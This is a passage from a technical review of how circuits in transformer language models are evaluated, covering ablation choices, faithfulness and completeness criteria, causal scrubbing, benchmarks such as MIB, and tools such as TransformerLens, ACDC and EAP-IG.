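One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It has two layers, but only the first MLP layer and the second layer's attention head do anything. Conmy and colleagues had included the direct edge from the input to that head in the correct circuit and penalized their search methods for missing it.

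The head uses that edge only to get the position of each character. This information is the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and the model works as before. Zero ablation erases it, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but their three search methods used or approximated resampling.

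Two of the methods also ablated whole nodes, although the correct circuit was a set of edges. Miller and colleagues adapted them to edges and redefined the correct circuit using resample ablation. All three methods then recovered it perfectly for X-Proportion and for a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

The disagreement here persists even though we know the whole program, which is strong evidence that a set of prompts doesn't determine a circuit by itself. The circuit needs the extra edge if it is meant to explain how the model computes the proportion, including how it keeps track of position, but not if it is meant to explain only how the output changes with the characters.

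### Restoring a signal and destroying it

The direction of the intervention matters even when the replacement values come from the same pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which components A, B and C form either an AND gate (C needs both A and B) or an OR gate (either is enough). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions of A and B add up.

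| How A and B combine | Corrupt A alone in a clean run (noising) | Restore A alone in a corrupted run (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | C fails | nothing changes |
| OR | nothing changes | C recovers |
| ADDER | C loses A's share | C regains A's share |

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising can therefore succeed in restoring the output at one late stage of a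 circuit and miss all the earlier stages.

OR gates occur in real models as backups, such as the IOI circuit's Backup Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups typically compensate for about 70% of a lost effect, so the remaining loss is still noticeable. The backups in the IOI circuit compensated for far more.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. It ranked the heads by the effect of each ablation and calculated the chance that a known backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. The paper's own ranking, which takes account of other ablated heads, scored 0.941–0.974 across replacement values. Ablating heads in combination therefore helped more than any change of replacement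 value.

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits by both noising and denoising, then sorted the edges by which search found them. An edge found only by noising suggests an AND gate, one found only by denoising suggests an OR gate, and one found by both suggests an ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, removing a single OR edge had little effect, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, as expected if those heads act as backups. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size, because otherwise some ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges.

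They then compared circuits with equal numbers of edges on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had found more of what the model uses. Yet the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well on their own. One edge of an OR gate is enough to keep the behaviour, so a test that ablates everything outside the circuit can't detect that the other edge is missing.

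### Learned replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a rule for choosing the replacement value. It divides the damage from an ablation into deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much a component matters.

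Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. If a component that distinguishes the inputs gives no signal, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component is instead given its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with a constant *a*, the same for every input, chosen to do the least damage:

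*a* = the constant that minimises the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the ablated model's output

Like zero or the mean, this constant contains no information about the current input. On average, it also does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the input. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, so it can't be lower either. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. There is no formula for the constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

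They tested each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from paired prompts. In the paired-prompt method, the replacement comes from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

| Replacement value | Mean damage (KL divergence) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
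|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random IOI sentence | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value from the paired three-name sentence | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. The optimal constant also gave the ranking closest to the one from paired prompts, without needing paired prompts. This is useful for behaviours that have no natural corrupted prompt. For example, when a model follows directions whose order matters, swapping two sentences changes the word at almost every position.

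For whole circuits, Li and Janson ran a new search method under each kind of ablation. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the full model 32% lower than the best under paired prompts and 62% lower than the best under mean ablation. Under optimal ablation, the search also found a circuit the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit with 29% less divergence. Under the other kinds of ablation, it found even smaller circuits with 84–85% less divergence than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take the narrower gap under optimal ablation as evidence for their ablation method, since experts had built the IOI circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. But this is evidence only if the hand-built circuit is roughly right, which a circuit score should test.

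They acknowledge that the learned constants may also bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. But the eight backup heads in the IOI task are a reason to take the risk seriously.

Zhang and colleagues tested optimal ablation on fixed circuits in 2026, learning all the replacement values together. It improved agreement with the full model for some docstring circuits, but large gaps remained for IOI. Poorly chosen replacement values therefore don't explain most of the IOI circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors.

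The name "optimal ablation" also covers more than one procedure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns a constant for each component in advance by minimising the loss on the task data. Li and Janson fit the constants to the circuit being tested, and minimise the distance from the full model's output, including its mistakes.

### Which choices have a right answer

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to explain how the model comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation to explain how it selects the right name once a name is due.

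X-Proportion shows that the conclusion holds for information that is constant across the prompts. But zero ablation is a crude way to bring that information into the task, because it also does damage unrelated to the information it removes. Averaging over ordinary web text would also erase the fact that a name comes next, with less risk of giving the model an unusual value. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts used to compute the mean.

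Several of the other effects have little to do with defining a task. The component type and token positions should match the circuit's description, so if a circuit consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions. The direction and set depend on the claim, since showing that a circuit is sufficient takes a different test from showing that it is necessary. A small averaging set introduces error, and researchers can enlarge it until the score stops changing.

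Either mean or resample ablation can be reasonable if the researchers say which they used and why, since the choice affects how hard the test is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most of their weights at zero, justifies using mean ablation by reporting that activation patching led to much less complete circuits. It also discusses the objections that mean ablation can put the model in an unusual state and remove variation the model needs.

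Other studies report results from more than one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in each direction, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all three interventions.

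*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. It divides a model's weights into small parts and requires that, on any given input, the output stay roughly the same when the unimportant parts are ablated, fully or partially, in any combination. The usual test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so a circuit could pass because two of the removed parts happen to cancel out, but it would fail the stricter test when only one of them was removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

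## When does a circuit count as faithful, complete and minimal?

The idea of ablating many different combinations of parts goes back to the IOI study. Wang and colleagues saw that the model kept working after they ablated all the Name Mover Heads, so they no longer trusted a single score for the whole circuit. They proposed three criteria, and most later tests are refinements of these criteria or challenges to them.

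### The three formulas

Each criterion uses F(C), the average logit difference over IOI sentences when only the circuit C is intact. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K removed.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C. The circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads.
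- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of the circuit's other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head matters, at least once certain others are gone.

The 87% for the IOI circuit comes from the faithfulness formula, with F(M) at 3.56 and F(C) 0.46 lower. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit from the three Name Mover Heads, the four S-Inhibition Heads, the two Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. It has half as many heads but is better by faithfulness alone, since it fell only 0.1 short of the model.

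A completeness test can detect that a circuit is missing half of an OR gate, which a faithfulness test can't. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model has two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task, so C₁ alone passes as faithful. But if K, the set of components removed from both the circuit and the model, is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds. The large difference shows that C₁ was incomplete.

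Backup heads create the same situation in GPT-2 small. The naive circuit, which omits them, looks sufficient until K is the set of three Name Mover Heads. When those heads are removed, the full model's backup heads take over, but the naive circuit has none.

The ablation also changes the Negative Name Mover Heads, which suppress the correct name less than before. One of them, 10.7, starts to promote it. Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as Backup Name Mover Heads because they belonged to no other class and their effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, made the model robust to losing heads, but they didn't test this.

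A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try them all. Wang and colleagues therefore chose K in three ways:

- at random, with every subset equally likely
- by class, for example all the S-Inhibition Heads
- by a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time, each time drawing a few of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adding the one with the largest effect

The random and class-based sets produced small differences for the full circuit and large ones for the naive circuit. The greedy search, however, found sets for which the full circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes. One combined a Negative Name Mover Head, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads, which revealed little about what the circuit lacked. The search found similarly large differences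 for the naive circuit, so both circuits failed the hardest test and its results did not distinguish between them.

The minimality test first removes a set K of other heads because a backup head may do nothing until they are gone. With the name movers and negative heads already removed, taking out backup head 9.0 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues counted this drop of 0.04 as a pass, though it is only about 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. At the other extreme, removing Duplicate Token Head 0.1 after the other two heads of its class lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60.

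Completeness has to hold for every subset K of the circuit, so testing a sample of subsets can't prove it, though a single failure would disprove it. Minimality needs only one favourable K for each head, and the researchers choose that K. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can pass even if removing it improves the circuit's performance. For example, removing Name Mover Head 9.6 after the other two Name Mover Heads raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

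### Toy networks that break the formulas

Niels and Iván (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, 2023–24) built toy networks in which the formulas contradict the ideas they are meant to express. In one, node A does the task perfectly by itself, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The network adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel, but the answer is wrong if only one of them is present. Ablation here means setting a node to zero, and F is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

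| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, −1} or {A, +1} | 0 | no | no | yes |
| {−1, +1} | 0 | no | no | no |

The whole network and A alone both pass all three tests, although two-thirds of the whole network is useless. Removing the two constants together would change nothing, but the minimality test measures only the effect of removing one more node. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should cover every group of nodes.

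The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, and deleting +1 makes it complete, even though "incomplete" suggests that a component is missing. When K is the empty set, the completeness formula becomes the faithfulness formula, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete, even if its fault is an extra component. The formula also doesn't test the effect of adding components, so you can't tell from a bad score whether the circuit has too few or too many.

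Whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on how finely researchers divide the network. The full network is minimal if they treat the two constants as separate nodes, but not if they treat them as one node, because removing that node has no effect.

These examples rely on zero ablation, since mean ablation would leave the constants unchanged. But the same problem can occur with mean ablation if the two nodes' outputs vary from prompt to prompt and always cancel. Mean-ablating one node would leave the other's variation in place. If that variation is large enough to change answers, a test based on accuracy would count both nodes as necessary.

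In another of their networks, node A does half of the task and B₁ does the other half while suppressing a backup, B₂, which takes over if B₁ is removed. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful and minimal but not complete, because removing B₁ halves the circuit's score but doesn't change the model's. A complete circuit must therefore contain every backup. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against this requirement. Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit in words as one that contains all the nodes the model uses to perform the task, and the model doesn't use B₂ on an ordinary prompt. An account of normal operation can reasonably leave B₂ out, but anyone predicting the effect of disabling B₁ needs to know about it.

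### Where zero lies on the scale

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a plain ratio, F(C)/F(M). Normalised faithfulness subtracts a baseline, the fully ablated model's score, from both numbers:

normalised faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the output metric and ∅ is the empty circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the proposed circuit 3.1. The plain ratio is 3.1/4.0, or 77.5%. The normalised score is 2.1/3.0, or 70%, because the circuit supplies 2.1 of the 3.0 points that the model's components add to the empty circuit's score.

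Normalising can also raise the score. If the replacement values push the output towards the wrong answer and the empty circuit scores −2.0, the same circuit gets 5.1/6.0, or 85%. The baseline depends on the ablation, so two normalised scores are comparable only if they use the same ablation. A normalised score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and it becomes unstable when the empty circuit scores nearly as high as the model.

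### Performing well and behaving like the model

A score above 100%, which a circuit can reach by omitting harmful components, is a good result for someone who wants to find the parts that do the task, but a bad one for someone who wants to reproduce the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MIB, separates these aims. It also avoids choosing a single circuit size by evaluating each search method's circuits over a range of sizes. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, its two scores are:

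CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under f(k) from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD (circuit–model distance) = area under |1 − f(k)| from k = 0 to k = 1

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. The table shows both metrics for two invented search methods, with each area approximated by straight lines between the values at four circuit sizes.

| Method | f(0) | f(0.25) | f(0.5) | f(1) | CPR | CMD |
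|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Y | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.36 |

Method Y has the higher CPR because it finds circuits that do the task better than the model, while Method X has the better CMD because its circuits are closer to the model. When no circuit outperforms the model, CMD is 1 − CPR, and the two scores rank methods in the same order.

A method can do well on both scores even if its smallest circuits, the ones people could most easily study, are poor, because half of the range of k covers circuits that keep more than half of the edges. CMD also uses a metric averaged over prompts, so errors in opposite directions can still cancel.

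MIB uses four tasks: IOI and arithmetic, which researchers had already studied extensively, and multiple-choice questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, which were added because they had been studied less. Researchers run each method on a training split to find circuits and can tune its settings on a validation split. The two best families of methods in the original comparison were attribution, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and mask optimisation, which learns which edges to keep.

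Later entries improved on those results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. The notable gains came from regularisation and from ensembles, which combine several methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes an ensemble entry that merged the scores different methods gave each edge, for example by taking their average, minimum or maximum. They also ran methods in sequence.

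Another entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (2025), scored whole paths through the network. It recovered the published IOI circuit and ranked near the top for GPT-2 small when it replaced path values with values from a counterfactual prompt. This worked better than ablating the paths, though in Qwen2.5 the two methods did not differ significantly. These gains show that search methods are getting better at what CPR and CMD measure, but neither score tests whether anyone has correctly explained what the circuit's parts do.

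### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into five statistical tests. Each test tries to reject a claim, called its null hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
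| Equivalence | the circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | do not reject it |
| Independence | the model's scores without the circuit are statistically independent of its scores when intact | do not reject it |
| Minimality | removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons | do not reject it for any edge |
| Sufficiency | the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | reject it |
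| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | reject it |

The minimality test requires irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed that the new edges did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing one of them. They repeated this 10,000 times each for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. Because they tested many edges, they also applied a correction to limit false alarms.

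They tested six circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits were known. The other four were published circuits for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and for docstring completion and induction in smaller transformers. Induction here means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
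|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which is some evidence that the tests work. But passing one of these three tests only means that the data did not refute the null hypothesis, and a test with little statistical power would also let a bad circuit pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

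The equivalence test also does not measure the size of a difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors would pass if it scored above the model as often as below it. The test's result on the IOI circuit is therefore compatible with a high average score.

The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than those containing 30%. In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

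In the necessity tests for IOI and greater-than, ablating the published circuit did even more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is insufficient evidence of the circuit's quality.

Some published circuits were larger than they needed to be. Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, and could delete about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit without making them less faithful. The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, but they tested heads, and could first remove others that masked a head's contribution. Shi and colleagues tested edges in the otherwise intact circuit, where an edge that serves only as a backup looks unnecessary. Deleting such edges to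 make a circuit minimal by Shi and colleagues' definition could make it less complete by Wang and colleagues' definition.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which components or edges belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing also checks what each part computes. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that produced the IOI study, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) as a general form of ablation.

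Researchers first write their hypothesis as a small graph of variables and match each variable to a part of the model. In one of Redwood's examples, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter.

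On the input (5, 6, 7), A should therefore carry only the fact that 5 is greater than 3. Researchers should be able to replace its activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3. They should be able to replace C's activation with one from any input at all. The algorithm works back from the output and makes a random permitted replacement at every point, all within the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, should stay the same. The score has the same form as normalised faithfulness:

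loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its outputs are matched with randomly permuted labels. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was about which three heads pass information to the output and what each one checks, and two more were about how the heads get that information. The first claim recovered 88% when combined with the second, 84% with the third and 72% with both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, which makes the test harder. Testing the most specific one mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

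In a two-layer model, a simple account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let information through more pathways and treated three heads as special cases, which raised the score to 86%. The low first score showed that the original account was too simple. The increase is weaker evidence for the final account, because letting more of the model's information through tends to raise the score anyway.

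These percentages also look better than the underlying losses. At 72% recovered, the parenthesis model's loss was 1.22, while always predicting the 26% base rate of balanced sequences would have given 0.573. The scrubbed model could do worse than a constant guess and still score 72% because 0% is set at the shuffled loss, which is above 4 for a model this confident.

The choice to compare average losses has a more serious consequence. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a false hypothesis recovers 100%. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, which allows scrubbing to replace that number at random:

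| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| either | the same | 50% | 2 |

Scrubbing changed the output in half of the cases, but the average error is still 2 because the improvements cancelled the damage. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because scrubbing based on a wrong hypothesis then has more room to improve some answers.

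Comparing the loss on each input before averaging would reveal the problem, since the average absolute change here is 1. But this can also fail, because an output that is 2 too high has the same loss as one that is 2 too low. Comparing the outputs directly would catch both cases.

Redwood's researchers didn't compare full outputs because they often want to explain why a model does well on average, and such a comparison would penalise a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random noise that is irrelevant to that explanation. Their argument is reasonable for claims about average performance, but not for claims about individual inputs.

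A circuit that matches the model's output on every input may still not capture its mechanism. Suppose a model computes the same quantity in three places, adds two of the results and subtracts the third. A circuit with only one of the two added results gives exactly the right output but leaves out two-thirds of the computation. Olah (2025) raises a related concern that replacing parts of a model with simpler, sparse approximations may produce the same result by a different algorithm, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Causal scrubbing can sometimes distinguish two such algorithms, but only if the hypothesis divides the computation into steps, because any sorting algorithm will pass if the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step.

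Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. In a later review, one of its creators said that it was moderately annoying to implement and gave explanations low scores, which the creator thought they deserved. Those scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on very small models, where an existing explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well.

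## Which tools and test tasks are reused, and which choices do they make for the researcher?

A method that is awkward to implement, as causal scrubbing was, is at a disadvantage against methods that researchers can run in a few lines of code. Ready-made software saves a lot of work, but someone else has already made choices about the output metric, the ablation, the graph and the prompts.

TransformerLens, NNsight, nnterp and pyvene give researchers access to a model's activations. ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) search for circuits. AutoCircuit, which Miller and colleagues released with their study of ablation, combines search methods with many kinds of ablation. CircuitKIT, a toolkit from July 2026, also evaluates circuits and uses them to modify models.

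### Access to activations

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens as a key practical tool for circuit experiments. Its hooks are points in the model where a researcher's code can store, change or replace an activation. Up to version 2, TransformerLens loaded each model's weights into its own implementation of a transformer. This let the same code work on every supported model, but any difference from the original implementation could affect the results.

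Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, criticises this approach for introducing a numerical mismatch but doesn't measure it. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports one measurement for Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. In half precision, the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is far smaller than GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI, but it could matter when researchers rank edges that barely change the output. Mixtral is unusually sensitive to rounding errors, because a small one can send a token to a different expert.

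The criticism no longer applies to the recommended way of loading models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that the April 2026 version keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and adds hooks around it. But the older loader still works, and some newer software depends on it. Seth and colleagues, for example, built CircuitKIT on the 2.x series and plan to support version 3.

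The new loader also changes a default. The old one rewrote the weights to simplify analysis, leaving the model's predictions the same apart from rounding. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, researchers now have to turn on this processing themselves. In models such as GPT-2, value biases make each attention head add a constant to its output, and one processing step moves these constants into a bias shared by the whole layer. Zero-ablating a head then leaves its constant in place, whereas with the original weights it removes the constant too. The same zero-ablation experiment can therefore give different scores depending on how the researcher loaded the model. Mean ablation avoids the problem because the average includes the constant.

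NNsight has always worked on models' original implementations. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) pair it with a remote service that runs experiments on very large models, so researchers don't need the hardware themselves. The library nnterp adds uniform names for the parts of different models, and pyvene carries out interventions from descriptions that researchers write.

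Using the original code can also introduce errors. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software, the layers of Llama and Qwen models started returning activations in a different format. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Checks built into nnterp caught the change on the first day. They test, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that interventions affect the output. Dumas acknowledges that the checks can still miss subtle bugs.

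### How ACDC removes edges

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, is the main search method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time:

1. The researcher chooses a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.
2. ACDC goes through the components from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a component, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. All the edges it has already removed stay corrupted.
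4. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the remaining graph. If removing the edge raised this number by less than τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise, ACDC puts it back.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current KL divergence is 0.200. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.204, ACDC removes it and compares the next edge with 0.204. If removing an edge would raise the divergence to 0.230, ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase over many removals.

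The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the result. If two edges form an OR gate, ACDC can remove the one it tests first, and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order mattered in their induction experiments.

The output metric enters only at step 4, so researchers can easily substitute another. Conmy and colleagues favoured KL divergence partly because it works for any next-token prediction and doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. It also gave the search a more stable target than logit difference, which a circuit can overshoot. When they tried to match the model's logit difference instead, ACDC discarded some components when the circuit's logit difference was above the model's, but would have kept the same components when it was below.

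They also compared the metrics by how well ACDC recovered published circuits. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the search separates the published circuit's edges from all the others across thresholds. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring completion | 0.982 | 0.972 |
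| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |

KL divergence wasn't the better metric for every search method, since a gradient-based pruning method adapted for comparison did slightly better with the task's own metric on all three tasks. KL divergence also didn't fully solve the problem of harmful components, because ACDC found the Negative Name Mover Heads only at very small thresholds.

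### How EAP and EAP-IG estimate the same effects

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. EAP, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all of the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. A gradient shows how quickly the output metric would change if an activation changed slightly. For each edge:

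estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric on the clean prompt

An activation is a list of numbers, so the calculation multiplies each pair of entries and adds up the results. The researcher averages the estimates over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute size and keeps the top *k*.

EAP assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the logit difference is three times the activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays at 3. Corrupting the activation lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP estimates that the edge has no effect.

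*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP-IG to deal with this. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. If the activation in the example is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 across five blends, the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. Multiplying by the change in activation, −2, gives an estimate of −2.4, much closer to the true effect of −3. In a real model, the activations may not move in equal steps, because EAP-IG blends the input embeddings and the model computes everything after them.

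Both methods calculate gradients of the output metric, which rules out KL divergence for EAP. On the clean prompt, KL divergence compares the model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because most of its blended inputs produce an output that differs from the clean one.

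EAP's estimates can be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of patching each edge in the small docstring model. The two were weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. EAP still recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP had selected improved recovery of the docstring circuit further.

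A method that recovers published circuits may still find unfaithful ones. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits from each method in GPT-2 small, with corrupted activations on all edges outside the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the other methods ranked highly. With the same task metric, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks in the study.

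The metric used in the search also affected these results. On IOI with logit difference, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching soon exceeded 0.8. When Hanna and colleagues used KL divergence for the search, EAP-IG no longer fell behind in this way.

### Choices that come with the software

The table compares the set-ups in the papers that introduced each method with those in CircuitKIT.

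| Choice | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitKIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output metric | KL divergence | task-specific metric | task-specific metric or KL divergence | logit difference by default |
| Replacement value | corrupted prompt | corrupted prompt | corrupted prompt | corrupted prompt for most searches; also zero or mean for evaluation |
| Parts that can be removed | edges between heads and MLP layers | edges between heads and MLP layers | edges between heads and MLP layers | heads and MLP layers, or neurons |
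| Circuit size | set by a threshold | set by the number of edges | set by the number of edges | set by the share of parts removed |

Switching methods can therefore change several things besides the search. For example, a researcher who moves from ACDC to EAP-IG, the method CircuitKIT recommends, also changes the metric from KL divergence to logit difference unless they change the setting.

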